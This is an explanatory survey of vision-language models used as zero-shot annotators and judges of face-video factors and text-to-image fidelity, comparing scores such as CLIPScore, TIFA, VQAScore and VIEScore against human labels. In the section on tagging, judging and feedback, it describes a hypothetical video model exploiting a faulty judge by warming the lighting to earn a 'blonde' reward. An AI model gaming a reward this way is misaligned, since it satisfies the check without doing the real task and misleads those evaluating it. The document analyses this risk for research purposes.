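# Vision-language models as zero-shot annotators and judges of semantic factors, and as sources of training feedback

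## Semantic factors, vision-language models and labels made without people

A vision-language model (VLM) is a machine-learning model that works on images and text together. Depending on its type, it scores how well a picture and a phrase match, or it answers questions about the picture in words. Researchers now use VLMs for work that human annotators used to do: listing the properties that vary across a collection of images or videos, labelling each item, and checking whether a generator's output has the intended property. Some have also proposed training other models on these judgements, though judgements that are usually right may still be unsuitable for training.

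### Factors in a collection of face videos

A semantic factor is a property that people can name and that varies between samples, such as hair colour or lighting in videos of people talking. Each factor has a set of possible values. *Disentanglement Beyond Static vs. Dynamic* (Barami, Berman and colleagues, 2025) uses eleven factors for VoxCelebOne, an unlabelled collection of YouTube interview videos cropped to the face. Hair colour has eight values, lighting has seven and glasses has two (yes or no). The paper divides the collection into 153,386 training clips of ten frames each. Labelling them means choosing one value for every factor in every clip, and paying people to make these almost 1.7 million choices would be expensive.

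*How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (2019) defines the factors of a dataset as interpretable properties that describe the difference between any two of its samples. More than one list of factors can meet this definition, so the list is a choice. For example, length and width describe a set of rectangles completely, but so do area and width. The values of each factor also involve choices. The eight hair colours include both "brown" and "dark", so for many clips two labels are defensible, and two annotators can disagree without either being wrong.

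Video adds a distinction between static factors, which keep their value for the whole clip (sex, glasses), and dynamic ones, which can differ from frame to frame (a smile, the position of the head). The distinction is not always clear. Barami and colleagues list lighting as dynamic, which is reasonable, but they also list shirt colour, which rarely changes within ten frames. They also point out that hair colour can seem to change when the light does. A labeller that works frame by frame would then report a change in hair colour when only the light had changed.

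### Latent representations, and why checking them takes labels

A clip of ten colour frames, each 64 pixels square, holds 122,880 numbers. Many models use an encoder to compress the clip into a much shorter list of numbers, called the latent representation, and a decoder to turn that list back into a close copy. Barami and colleagues tried lists of 64 to 512 numbers for several of their models. In an ordinary model, the individual numbers have no particular meaning, and changing one may age a face, shift the background and darken the room all at once.

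Disentanglement is the degree to which separate parts of the list control separate semantic factors. In the notation of Barami and colleagues, $z$ is the list and each factor $f_i$ has its own set $J_i$ of positions. The numbers at those positions should control $f_i$ and nothing else. A factor may well need several positions, but ideally no position belongs to two factors. *Independent Density Estimation* (2025) gives the example of a representation $[r, g, b, s]$, in which the first three numbers encode an object's colour and the fourth its shape. With a similar representation for faces, someone could change a speaker's hair colour without changing anything else about the person. This kind of edit is still too hard with real faces. When Barami and colleagues trained their best model on VoxCelebOne and swapped only the part representing sex, the output was blurred and the background remained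 entangled with the change.

One standard way to test whether a model has succeeded across thousands of clips is to keep the numbers assigned to hair colour, randomise all the others, decode the result and use a classifier to read every factor from the new clip. Ideally, the hair colour always matches the original clip, while the other factors match it no more often than chance. This test needs labels at several points. Someone must first work out which positions in the list correspond to hair colour, usually by comparing the numbers with labels. The classifier must be trained on labelled examples, and the tester needs the true hair colour of the original clip.

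Labels are also hard to do without for a theoretical reason. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that no method can be relied on to find a disentangled representation from unlabelled data alone, unless its built-in assumptions happen to suit the data. Suppose a model generates face clips from two independent random numbers with the same bell-shaped distribution, one for the age of the face and one for the lighting. Treating the two numbers as coordinates and rotating them by 45 degrees gives a new pair that is also independent and bell-shaped, but each new number is a mixture of age and lighting. A second model that starts from the mixed numbers, undoes the rotation and then proceeds like the first will generate exactly the same distribution of clips, so the clips cannot be used to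 tell which model is disentangled. The theorem extends this from bell curves to any set of independent, continuously distributed latent numbers, and shows that infinitely many such mixings exist.

To find out whether methods do better in practice, where data have structure they might exploit, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models on seven synthetic or tightly controlled data sets. The random starting point of training and the chosen settings mattered more than the method. Labels on one data set also did not help much with another. Settings picked for a high disentanglement score did at least as well as a random choice in 80.7% of trials on the same data set with the same measure, but in only 59.3% on a different data set. So somebody with unlabelled face videos cannot tune a model on labelled cartoon figures and assume the same settings will work on the videos.

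### Two kinds of vision-language model

A VLM can supply the missing labels, and there are two main designs. Contrastive models place images and texts in one shared space. The best-known is CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). Its image encoder and text encoder produce lists of numbers of the same length. OpenAI trained them on 400 million pairs of images and accompanying texts. Each training step takes a batch of pairs and moves the numbers for each image towards those for its own text and away from those for the other texts in the batch. After training, a photograph of a brown-haired woman lies closer to "a woman with brown hair" than to "a woman with grey hair". To label hair colour, a user writes one phrase for each value and picks the phrase closest to the image.

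The raw distance between an image and a text is harder to interpret than a comparison of distances among candidates. In *Will It Zero-Shot?*, Robbins, Liu and colleagues (2026) note that images and texts about the same concept form separate clusters in CLIP's embedding space, so a fixed similarity threshold is a poor test of whether the model has captured the concept.

Generative vision-language models produce text. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) divides them into a visual encoder, a language model, and a mechanism that makes the encoder's output available to the language model. The language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing the probability of each next token from the image, the question and the answer so far. In LLaVA, introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), the connecting mechanism was only a single trainable matrix between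 CLIP's image encoder and an existing language model. Training raises the probability of the correct answer to each question about an image (*Learning an Image Editing Model without Image Editing Pairs*, 2025). Qwen3-VL follows the same plan on a larger scale (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). It also accepts video, with a time stamp written as text before each group of frames, so a user can ask what hair colour appears in a clip.

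Contrastive and generative vision-language models overlap. The image encoder in Qwen3-VL, a generative model, started out as SigLIP 2, a contrastive model in the CLIP tradition. When *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compared encoders by how well a language model performed with each of them, versions of SigLIP 2 took the first nine places. A detail that the contrastive encoder fails to record is therefore likely to be missing from the generative model's answer too, even if the answer is fluent. Generative models can also be adapted for matching. *Ovis-Embedding* (2026) removes the text output layer from Qwen3.5, a generative model, and uses the model's internal representations to match inputs.

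Contrastive and generative models still have different strengths. *Let ViT Speak* (2026) measured how often a model ranks a correct caption first for a given photograph. SigLIP 2 did so for 95.9% of photographs and the original CLIP for 87.7%. The best of the paper's own generative models, which ranked captions by the probability it assigned them, reached 63.7%. At finding the photograph for a given caption, the same generative model beat CLIP (72.5% against 66.9%), but the newer contrastive models and another generative model, IG Captioner, scored higher. These generative models are modest and the task is caption matching, so the figures are weak evidence of how well a large VLM would answer a direct question about hair colour.

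Both kinds can work zero-shot, meaning that the user describes the task in words and supplies no labelled examples. In computer vision, the term used to mean recognizing object categories absent from the training set, and the CLIP paper widened it to cover whole tasks and datasets. A zero-shot model may still have seen similar pictures in training. CLIP's 400 million captioned training images, for example, presumably included many people with brown hair.

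The text a user has to write depends on the model. CLIP needs a list of candidate phrases, which OpenAI's *CLIP* announcement describes as simply the names of the categories. A generative model needs a question, preferably with the permitted answers listed, because a free answer still has to be converted into a label. *Zero-Shot Vision-Language Models for Classroom Engagement Recognition* (2026) used both kinds of model to rate how engaged students look. CLIP picked the closest description of an engagement level. BLIP-VQA, an older question-answering model, produced replies such as "not very", which the researchers converted into levels with a hand-made lookup table.

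Naming the categories is easy, but a user without labels has no straightforward way to find out whether the resulting classifier is any good. Robbins and colleagues use the example of someone who wants to tell monarch butterflies from viceroys. The classifier may be bad because both words have other meanings, the two insects look alike, and web captions may use the wrong name. "Hair colour" is an easier case, though "dark" could refer to the hair or to the room.

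### Tagging, judging and feeding back

Given the face videos, a VLM can serve in three roles, which people often conflate because the prompt can be identical for each.

As a tagger, the VLM goes through the unlabelled clips, proposes factors and gives each clip a value for each factor. This produces a table with one row per clip and one column per factor. A mistake puts a wrong entry in the table but doesn't change the clip, and someone can correct the entry later.

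A VLM acting as a judge assesses another model's outputs. For example, when a video model edits a clip to make a speaker's brown hair blonde, the VLM classifies the resulting hair colour. Its classifications over many such trials give the video model's score. The VLM's mistakes make this score inaccurate but don't change the video model itself. If the mistakes affect two competing video models about equally, the better one may still score higher, even though both scores are wrong. Researchers can estimate the VLM's error rate by comparing its classifications with reference labels, which come from people or from the program that generated the data.

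A judgement becomes a feedback signal when it enters a training objective, the quantity that training tries to raise or lower. Barami and colleagues suggest using VLMs this way at the end of their paper, but they did not test it. *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels* (2019) points out that the usual measures of disentanglement all need labels, so they cannot serve as objectives for training without labels. If a VLM supplies the labels, those measures can become training objectives.

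The training of Qwen3-VL falls in between. Its developers had an earlier model, Qwen2.5-VL, find and annotate objects in unlabelled images, and they used scoring models built from the same family to filter out weak answers before training. These judgements influenced what Qwen3-VL learned. But the scorers rated answers that already existed, and no answer changed in response to its rating, so their errors could let bad answers through without causing more of the same type to appear.

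When a judge's answers are used as training feedback, its error rate can rise even though the judge itself doesn't change. Suppose a judge labels brown hair as blonde whenever the light is warm and yellow, and is otherwise always right. If one in twenty brown-haired clips in a collection has such light, the judge is 95% accurate on the brown-haired clips, which is good enough for most tagging and for many comparisons between models. Suppose a video model is then trained to turn brown hair blonde, and is rewarded whenever the judge answers "blonde". The model can earn the reward by recolouring the hair or by warming the light. Training uses only the judge's answers, so it reinforces whichever change raises the reward more readily. If that is warming the light, the model will produce more and more warmly lit clips of people with brown hair, and the judge's error rate on the model's brown-haired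 clips will climb from one in twenty towards all of them. The 95% figure applied to the original collection, and training has moved the model towards producing the kind of clip the judge mislabels.

If recolouring the hair were the easier change, training with the same faulty judge would have produced the right behaviour. Adding a second question about the lighting, answered reliably, would penalise the shortcut. If the judge's 5% of errors fell on clips at random, the reward would be noisier, but there would be no shortcut to find. The judge's accuracy is the same in all of these cases, so accuracy alone can't show whether a judgement that is good enough to measure with is also good enough to train on.

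## Finding the factors in unlabelled images and assigning their values

Barami and colleagues tagged their face videos with GPT-4o, a generative model from OpenAI, though their software also works with other models, such as Qwen2.5. The procedure can run zero-shot, or users can add a few labelled examples to the prompts.

### From pairs of clips to a table of labels

The tagger shows the VLM two clips at a time and asks which visual attributes differ and which stay the same. For example, the VLM might answer that the hair is blue in one clip and red in the other. After many comparisons, a language model groups descriptions of the same property, and each group becomes a candidate factor.

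The tagger then drops candidates that come up in too few comparisons. The user sets the threshold, and the paper gives 10% as an example. If a share $p$ of the clips has some yes-or-no property, two clips picked at random differ in it with probability $2p(1-p)$. To reach 10%, the property must occur in at least 5.3% of clips if the VLM mentions the difference every time, and in at least about 11% if the VLM mentions it half the time. So a factor can be dropped because few clips have the property or because the VLM seldom mentions it.

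The procedure uses representative clips to mark each remaining factor as static or dynamic. The VLM then lists the values that each factor takes in the data and condenses them into a short set. To label a clip, the VLM receives the clip, the factor and the permitted values, and must pick one value even if several fit or none does.

On VoxCelebOne, the tagger discovered six factors: background colour, hair style, hair colour, sex, lighting and shirt colour. Barami and colleagues added age group, skin colour, glasses, facial hair and earrings by hand. It is odd that the tagger missed age, and the threshold alone is unlikely to explain it, because two speakers picked at random will often belong to different age groups. More likely, GPT-4o seldom mentioned age or the grouping step lost it. GPT-4o labelled glasses almost perfectly once they had been added, so a model can be good at labelling a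 factor that it failed to propose.

### Proposing factors from a caption

*GELDA* (Kabra, Lewis and Balakrishnan, 2023), an older system, gets the factors from a language model that is not given the images. GELDA starts from a caption such as "a photo of a bird" and prompts GPT-3.5 for ten categories that visually distinguish such pictures, then for five examples of each category. The answers vary from run to run, so GELDA repeats the prompts and keeps the most frequent answers.

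The program also asks GPT-3.5 whether the examples in a category are objects, and the answer determines which vision model labels the images. For objects such as a sofa, the program uses OWLv2, a detector that searches an image for whatever the text names, and accepts any detection that scores above 0.3. For properties of the whole image, such as style or habitat, it uses BLIP, which scores how well an image matches a caption. BLIP compares the image with one caption for each of the five values and with the original plain caption. The value whose caption scores highest becomes the label if that caption also scores higher than the plain one. Otherwise the image gets no label in that category.

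Kabra and colleagues also measured the discovery step, which Barami and colleagues' accuracy figures don't cover. They took three collections that people had already labelled (clothes, birds, and the celebrity photographs of CelebA) and counted how many of the human-chosen attributes closely matched one of GPT-3.5's proposals in meaning. GPT-3.5 recovered more of these attributes when asked for more categories and examples, but for clothes and faces, extra examples were mostly redundant once there were ten categories. It still missed a number of the human-chosen attributes.

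A language model working from a caption can propose a property too rare to pass the 10% threshold. But it has no information about what varies in the collection, and some of its value sets were useless. For cars, the values in the category "features" included "object detection" and "edge detection", which are techniques for analysing images. GPT-3.5 had evidently used the word in its computer-vision sense. The permitted shapes for birds were square, circle, triangle, pentagon and diamond. Barami and colleagues' tagger is less likely to make such mistakes because it draws its values from the clips.

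GELDA's labelling was also uneven. Kabra and colleagues scored it by the probability that a random image with an attribute ranks above a random image without it, so random guessing would score 0.5. On CelebA, BLIP averaged 0.74, with 0.99 for eyeglasses and 0.25, well below chance, for high cheekbones. OWLv2 did better than BLIP on beards (0.95 against 0.72) but far worse on smiles (0.54 against 0.96). They concluded that their system could complement human annotators but was not accurate enough to replace them.

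### A test on 100 clips

To test GPT-4o's labels, Barami and colleagues annotated 100 VoxCelebOne samples by hand and counted how often the two sets matched. The 95% confidence intervals in the table were calculated here from the sample size with Wilson's formula.

| Factor | Proposed by | Number of values | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | GPT-4o | 2 | 1.00 | 0.96–1.00 |
| Glasses | researchers | 2 | 0.99 | 0.95–1.00 |
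| Facial hair | researchers | 2 | 0.95 | 0.89–0.98 |
| Background colour | GPT-4o | 16 | 0.92 | 0.85–0.96 |
| Skin colour | researchers | 3 | 0.89 | 0.81–0.94 |
| Hair colour | GPT-4o | 8 | 0.84 | 0.76–0.90 |
| Earrings | researchers | 2 | 0.82 | 0.73–0.88 |
| Hair style | GPT-4o | 11 | 0.81 | 0.72–0.87 |
| Lighting | GPT-4o | 7 | 0.72 | 0.63–0.80 |
| Age group | researchers | 5 | 0.65 | 0.55–0.74 |
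| Shirt colour | GPT-4o | 10 | 0.63 | 0.53–0.72 |

With only 100 samples, the true accuracy for shirt colour could plausibly be from 0.53 to 0.72, and the perfect score for sex is compatible with an error rate of almost 4%. Lighting, age and shirt colour could easily rank in a different order in another sample, but the gap between sex and shirt colour is far too large to be due to chance.

Accuracy can also overstate a tagger's ability when one value dominates, and the paper does not give the share of each value. CelebA gives a rough idea of those shares. *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (Wu, Bezold and colleagues, 2022) examined 10,136 CelebA images, whose labels mark eyeglasses in 4.7% and earrings in 20%. A tagger that always answered "no" would score 0.95 on glasses and 0.80 on earrings. If interview guests wear glasses and earrings about as often as the celebrities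 in CelebA, GPT-4o's 0.99 for glasses still reflects real recognition, but its 0.82 for earrings is barely better than always answering "no".

### Missed details, unclear clips and bad value sets

When GPT-4o's label differs from the person's, the model may have missed something visible in the clip, such as a thin pair of glasses. The clip may also be too unclear for anyone to tell, since an earring may cover only a pixel or two in such small frames. Or the value set may be flawed, with more than one correct answer or none.

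The value sets for VoxCelebOne have many overlaps and gaps. Among the hair colours, "dark" overlaps with both "black" and "brown". The lighting values (bright, dark, dim, warm, cool, natural and artificial) mix brightness, colour and source. A room lit by a lamp in the evening is dim, warm and artificial, so three of the seven answers are correct, but the tagger can give only one. Hair can also be both "long" and "wavy". The shirt colours leave out grey, so a grey shirt has to count as "dark" or "light". None of the sets has a value for "not visible", although a crop around the face can cut off most of the shirt.

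Overlaps like these can lower accuracy a lot. If 32 of the 100 clips showed hair that fits both "black" and "dark", and the person and GPT-4o each picked one of the two at random, they would disagree on about 16 clips. That would account for the entire shortfall in hair colour, even if neither misjudged the hair. The true number of such clips is unknown, and overlap doesn't always have such a large effect. The set for background colour also contains "dark" and "light" beside the ordinary colours, yet GPT-4o matched the human labels 92% of the time, perhaps because it and the person both favoured the ordinary colour names.

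Barami and colleagues attribute the low scores for lighting and shirt colour to visual ambiguity, which affects people as well. That is plausible, but they don't report how often two people agree on these clips, so the highest score a tagger could reasonably reach is unknown. A second annotator would also help separate the causes of the low scores. If two people agree and GPT-4o gives a different answer, the model has probably made a mistake. If the two people disagree, the problem is more likely the clip or the value set, and merging "black" with "dark" would resolve the disagreement if the value set was the cause.

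The remedies differ too. A stronger model than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, should miss fewer details. For unclear clips, the tagger needs a "can't tell" option. Lighting needs separate questions about brightness, colour and source, however good the model is.

### How often people agree with each other

Wu and colleagues provide a rough substitute for the missing human comparison. They had two people independently answer CelebA's forty yes-or-no questions for 1,000 of its face images. The two disagreed about eyeglasses on 3 images, sex on 23 and earrings on 50. They disagreed more often about whether the person was young (169 images), had black hair (232) or had brown hair (284, which means they agreed on 72%).

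Compared with these figures, GPT-4o's 0.84 for hair colour may be about as good as the task allows. For earrings, the two people agreed on 95% of images, but GPT-4o matched the human label on 82% of clips. Either the model missed earrings that a person could see, or the earrings were not visible in the small frames. The comparison is only approximate because the two studies used different images and questions.

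Some of the disagreements came from loose definitions. In all three disputes about eyeglasses, the person had pushed the glasses up onto the head, and a one-line rule would have resolved them. For one attribute, whether the mouth is slightly open, Wu and colleagues wrote a detailed rule and added the value "information not visible" for cases such as a person holding a microphone in front of their face. The same value could apply to interview clips.

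Reference labels can also be wrong. Wu and colleagues checked 500 CelebA images labelled as showing a goatee and rejected the label for 57% of them. The rejection rate was 43% for baldness but only 3% for eyeglasses. A tagger that labelled every goatee correctly would therefore score badly against CelebA's labels.

Lu and Zhong (2024), in *Can Vision-Language Models Replace Human Annotators*, compared CelebA's labels with those of LLaVA-NeXT, an open model descended from LLaVA. Over 1,000 images and all forty attributes, the two sources agreed 79.5% of the time. Agreement was 97% for eyeglasses but only 46% for brown hair, below the 50% expected from a coin toss. Two reviewers then re-examined every disagreement. They sided with the model more often on twenty attributes and with CelebA more often on the other twenty. They decided 28 of the 30 disputes about eyeglasses for CelebA and 116 of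 the 130 about blond hair for the model.

Lu and Zhong also found that commercial annotation services charged between $530 and $2,420 for 40,000 labels, while running LLaVA-NeXT on rented hardware cost about $4. At those rates, the almost 1.7 million labels for VoxCelebOne would cost between $22,000 and $102,000 from people and less than $200 from the model. The savings would pay for a second and third human opinion on a few hundred clips.

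### Recent comparisons with human annotators

GPT-4o's strengths on other face images resemble those on VoxCelebOne. In *FaceBench* (2025), a large set of questions about facial attributes, it scored 82 on glasses, 70 on earrings, 69 on hair and 59 on age. GPT-4o was about 8% behind people where the benchmark tested both.

*EquiSteer* (Gaintseva et al., 2026) makes the comparison missing for VoxCelebOne. GPT-4o, CLIP and two people labelled the same 600 computer-generated pictures of people for gender, eyeglasses or race. On gender, all four agreed almost perfectly. On eyeglasses, the two people agreed on 99% to 100% of images, and GPT-4o matched each of them on at least 98%. CLIP matched them on only 68% to 69% of the images from one generator and 88% of those from the other. Since the two people hardly ever disagreed, CLIP must have missed glasses that were easy to see.

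Race was harder to label. Choosing among five values, the two people agreed with each other on about 79% of images. GPT-4o agreed with one of them on 95% and with the other on 83% to 86%, while CLIP's agreement was around 50%. GPT-4o thus agreed with each person at least as often as they agreed with each other. However, both the people and GPT-4o could answer "uncertain", an option that Barami and colleagues' multiple-choice format lacks. In a larger run on about 1,600 images per generator, Gaintseva and colleagues excluded the images on which GPT-4o was uncertain, which for race was about a fifth of them. A tagger that had to label those images as well would probably do worse.

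*DifFRACT* (2026), a study of how image generators work internally, used a VLM as an additional rater and found lower agreement with human annotators on questions about counting and reflections. In four of the five experiments with three human annotators, the VLM agreed with an individual annotator about as often as two annotators agreed with each other. In experiments with a single annotator, agreement fell to 0.72 for counting objects, although the two counts were within one of each other on 96% of images, and to 0.63 for whether a reflection had disappeared. In one group of 85 images, the annotator judged the reflection gone in 44 and the VLM in only 16, and an error this one-sided won't average out over a large collection.

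Labels still need human checks even when several models agree on them. In *Which private attributes do VLMs agree on and predict well?*, Hrynenko, Baranouskaya and colleagues (2026) used three open models to label 8,000 photographs for the presence of 67 kinds of private information, such as a person's age group or hair colour. The models labelled attributes as present more often than the human annotators had. The researchers then re-examined 50 images for each of five attributes, choosing cases where all three models had labelled the attribute present and the human annotator had labelled it absent. The models were right in 64% of these cases for age group, usually because the original annotator had overlooked something, but in 22% for hair colour and 18% for gender. Many of the models' errors involved statues, drawings and dolls, which the re-annotators did not count as people. The prompt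 had referred to "any subject in the image", so the models may have recognised the statues correctly but applied a different definition from the one the researchers intended.

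## Turning an image and a question into a score

Unlike a tagger, which chooses a value from a list, a judge has to assess how well an image fits a request. Researchers have found several ways to turn that assessment into a number or a ranking. Suppose someone asks an image generator for "a red cup to the left of a blue plate" and gets a blue cup to the left of a red plate. The objects and their positions are right, but the colours are swapped. Depending on the method, this image can get almost as high a score as a correct one, a little over half marks, or close to zero.

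### Similarity between embeddings

The cheapest method uses a contrastive model. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, designed it for judging captions of existing photographs, and others later applied it to images generated from text. CLIP turns the image into a vector $v$ and the text, with "A photo depicts" in front, into a vector $c$. The score is

$$\text{CLIPScore}(c, v) = 2.5 \times \max(\cos(c, v),\, 0)$$

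The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Hessel and colleagues generally saw values from about 0 to 0.4, and the factor of 2.5 stretches that range to run from 0 to 1.

An accurate description of the cup image, "a blue cup to the left of a red plate", contains the same ten words as the request in a different order. For vectors of length 1, the image's cosines with the two texts can't differ by more than the distance between the two text vectors. So if CLIP places the texts close together, the image gets nearly the same score for the request it doesn't match as for the accurate description.

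CLIP often places such texts close together. *VQAScore* (Lin, 2024) traces this to CLIP's training, in which the other captions in a batch are mostly unrelated to the image. Recognising the main objects is usually enough to pick out the right caption. A batch rarely contains a second caption about a cup and a plate with the colours reversed, so CLIP can do well in training without encoding which colour belongs to which object.

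Test results fit this explanation. Hessel and colleagues tested CLIPScore on FOIL, an existing dataset that pairs true captions with copies containing one plausible but wrong noun, such as "bicycle" for "motorcycle". CLIPScore ranked the true caption higher 87% of the time. It is much worse at detecting changes in word order. Each puzzle in the Winoground benchmark has two images and two captions that use the same words in a different order. Lin, Pathak and colleagues found in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* (2024) that CLIPScore matched both images to the right captions in 27.8% of puzzles. Guessing would succeed in 25%, and people succeed in 89.5%. *An Examination of the Robustness of Reference-Free Image Captioning Evaluation Metrics* (2023) reports the same weakness in CLIPScore and two related scores, even though all three correlate well with human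 judgements overall.

### Yes-or-no questions about each part

A generative VLM can check an image against a text request piece by piece. *TIFA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses the language model GPT-3 to list the elements of the text (objects, colours, counts, positions and so on) and write two questions about each, one whose answer should be yes ("is the cup red?") and one whose answer is the element itself ("what colour is the cup?"). A second language model answers the questions from the text alone, and the program drops those on which the two models disagree. A VLM then answers the remaining questions from the image, and the score is the share of its answers that match the expected ones.

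Hu and colleagues compared TIFA and CLIPScore with human ratings of 800 generated images. The rank correlation with the ratings (1 for an identical order, 0 for no relation) was 0.60 for TIFA and 0.33 for CLIPScore.

Cho, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Davidsonian Scene Graph*, tightened the questions. Each one covers a single fact, no fact comes up twice, and the program records which questions depend on which others. For the cup and plate, the questions would be:

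| Question | Depends on | Answer for the image |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a cup? | nothing | yes |
| Is there a plate? | nothing | yes |
| Is the cup red? | the cup | no |
| Is the plate blue? | the plate | no |
| Is the cup to the left of the plate? | the cup and the plate | yes |

The image gets 3 out of 5, or 0.6. The dependencies make no difference here because both objects are present, but they matter when one is missing. VLMs of that time sometimes said that an image contained no motorcycle and then that the motorcycle was blue. Davidsonian Scene Graph handles this by changing the answer to "no" for every question that depends on one answered "no". An image of only a blue plate therefore gets 2 out of 5. Without the rule, a mistaken "yes" about the cup's position would raise its score to 3, the same as the image with both objects.

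With PaLI, a VLM from Google, this rule raised agreement between the model's answers and people's from 65.2% to 73.8%. But the correlation between the total score and human ratings of the whole image hardly changed (0.570 without the rule, 0.571 with it). The rule is therefore useful mainly when the individual answers matter, for example to check whether an edit changed the hair colour.

A fraction is easier to interpret than a cosine. Cho and colleagues note that a CLIPScore of 0.3 is rather low for a realistic image but high for pixel art, whereas 3 out of 5 means the same for both. But very different images can get the same fraction. A green cup to the right of a blue plate also scores 3 out of 5, as does a green cup to the left of a yellow plate. The list of answers distinguishes the original image from the first of these but not from the second, because none of the five questions identifies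 the cup's actual colour. TIFA's open question about the colour would identify it.

The fraction also gives every question the same weight, although Hu and colleagues told their human raters to treat a missing object as worse than a wrong attribute. The questions cover only what the request mentions, so an otherwise correct picture with an unrequested elephant behind the plate would still get 5 out of 5.

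### The probability of "yes" to a single question

Lin and colleagues dropped the breakdown into parts. Their VQAScore puts the whole description into one question and takes the probability that the VLM's answer is "Yes":

$$\text{VQAScore} = P(\text{“Yes”} \mid \text{image}, \text{“Does this figure show ‘\{text\}’? Please answer yes or no.”})$$

The VLM already computes the probability of answering "yes", so using it as a score takes no extra training. The probability also keeps information that a written answer loses. Two images that would both get a written "no" might have "yes" probabilities of 0.40 and 0.01, and the first is probably closer to the request.

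If the VLM links each colour to its object, the swapped cup and plate should get a low score, perhaps 0.05, but so would a picture of a horse. The single number doesn't show which part of the request failed, or that most of it succeeded. A middling score is also hard to interpret, because it may mean that the colours are hard to make out or that the request is ambiguous.

On Winoground, Lin and colleagues ran several methods with the same VLM, LLaVA-1.5. VQAScore matched both images to the right captions in 45.5% of puzzles, compared with 22.8% for TIFA and 21.0% for Davidsonian Scene Graph. The lower scores were partly due to bad generated questions, such as "is the someone talking angrily?" for the caption "someone talks on the phone angrily while another person sits happily". LLaVA-1.5 also contributed by answering "yes" to 80% of the Davidsonian questions whose correct answer was "no".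 Ties probably lowered the scores too, because a handful of questions allows only a handful of different scores. With a VLM that Lin and colleagues trained themselves, VQAScore reached 60%.

They also built a benchmark, GenAI-Bench, from 1,600 prompts by graphic designers, many of which involve counting, comparison or negation. Three people rated each image or video from 1 to 5. The first study collected 15,810 ratings, covering 527 of the prompts and ten generators, and VQAScore correlated with them more closely than earlier automatic scores did. On DrawBench, an older set of prompts, VQAScore ranked an image that people had accepted above one they had rejected 85% of the time, compared with 79% for Davidsonian Scene Graph and 49% for CLIPScore, which is no better than chance. These results date from the time of DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion XL, and both generators and VLMs have changed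 a great deal since.

For video, Lin and colleagues averaged the score over frames, and as few as four frames gave nearly the best agreement with human ratings. An average works well for static factors such as glasses, but for a dynamic factor such as a smile, a medium average could come from a faint smile throughout or a broad one in half the frames.

### Ratings with reasons

A user can also ask a VLM for a rating directly. Ku, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *VIEScore*, have the model write its reasons first and then give several ratings from 0 to 10. Some of the ratings, $\alpha_1, \alpha_2, \ldots$, concern how well the image meets the request. The others, $\beta_1, \beta_2, \ldots$, concern how natural and undistorted it looks, and for these the model gets the image without the request, so that the request can't confuse it. The overall score is

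$$O = \sqrt{\min(\alpha_1, \alpha_2, \ldots) \times \min(\beta_1, \beta_2, \ldots)}$$

Because the minimum is used, a high rating on one criterion can't make up for a low one on another of the same kind. For the cup image, the model might write that both objects are in place but have each other's colours, and give 3 for the match, 9 for naturalness and 8 for lack of distortion. The overall score would be $\sqrt{3 \times 8}$, or about 4.9. An image that matched the request well (8) but looked badly distorted (3) would get the same score, so the overall score alone doesn't show whether an image fails to match the request or looks distorted. The written reasons do show this, if they are accurate.

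With GPT-4o as the judge, VIEScore had a correlation of 0.40 with human ratings across seven image-generation and editing tasks, compared with 0.45 between human raters. On how well images generated from text matched the request, GPT-4o did as well as a human rater (0.50 for both), while LLaVA reached 0.18 and CLIPScore was slightly below zero. But a correlation of 0.50 between people is low, which means the human ratings used for comparison were noisy. GPT-4o was weaker on visual quality, where its correlation with human ratings was 0.25, compared with 0.36 between people.

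Lin reports that models asked directly for a score out of 100 often give most images a similar number, such as 90, whether or not the images match the text. Two images with the same rating may therefore differ a lot in quality.

The newer methods' advantage over CLIPScore also depends on the test. *Who Evaluates the Evaluations?* (Saxon et al., 2024) tested whether scores correctly rank images by their errors. TIFA, Davidsonian Scene Graph and VIEScore did not significantly outperform CLIPScore, particularly on a hard set of naturally occurring generator errors. A correlation over images from strong and weak generators can be high because the score separates the two groups. Ranking several flawed attempts at one request is a different task, closer to what a judge must do during training.

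### Choosing between two images

The judge can instead receive the request and two images and pick the one that fits better. This avoids having to define a 7 out of 10, and small differences may be easier to detect side by side. But the result depends on the other image. The judge should prefer a correct image to the one with the blue cup and red plate, but it would probably prefer the latter to a picture of a lone cup. Neither result shows whether the chosen image meets the request. If both images have the wrong colours, the judge must still pick one unless it may declare a tie. Some judges also favour whichever image comes first, a tendency known as position bias.

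A method that scores single images can also be used to choose between two, by scoring both and taking the one with the higher score. Lin and colleagues tried this on 100 pairs from Pick-a-Pic, a collection of human preferences. VQAScore picked the image that people preferred in 84 pairs, VIEScore with GPT-4 Vision in 78 and CLIPScore in 76. A hundred pairs are too few to rank these methods with confidence. CLIPScore's respectable result is not very surprising, because two images from the same prompt usually differ in more ways than which object has which colour.

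Many pairwise choices can produce a scale. The standard Bradley–Terry model gives each image $i$ a strength $s_i$ and assumes that image $i$ beats image $j$ with probability $1/(1+e^{-(s_i - s_j)})$. Strengths fitted to many choices are only relative, because adding 10 to all of them leaves every probability unchanged. Even the best image on the scale may therefore be wrong. Some evaluators can both judge single images and choose between pairs. *T2I-Eval-R1* (2025) tests one such evaluator on single images against TIFA's judgements of faithfulness. For pairs, the evaluator outputs a confidence for its choice, and the paper tests it against human preferences.

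### How far older scores have drifted

An automatic score that agrees with human judgement at its release may stop agreeing later. GenEval, a popular benchmark from 2023, uses an object detector trained on ordinary photographs to find the objects in an image and CLIP to identify their colours. At its release, it agreed with human judgement on 83% of images. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with eight generators and more than 23,000 human annotations. The table shows the percentage of images that GenEval and people each accepted for six of the generators.

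| Generator | GenEval | People |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5 | 56.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6 | 77.0 |
| Bagel | 78.8 | 87.7 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 |
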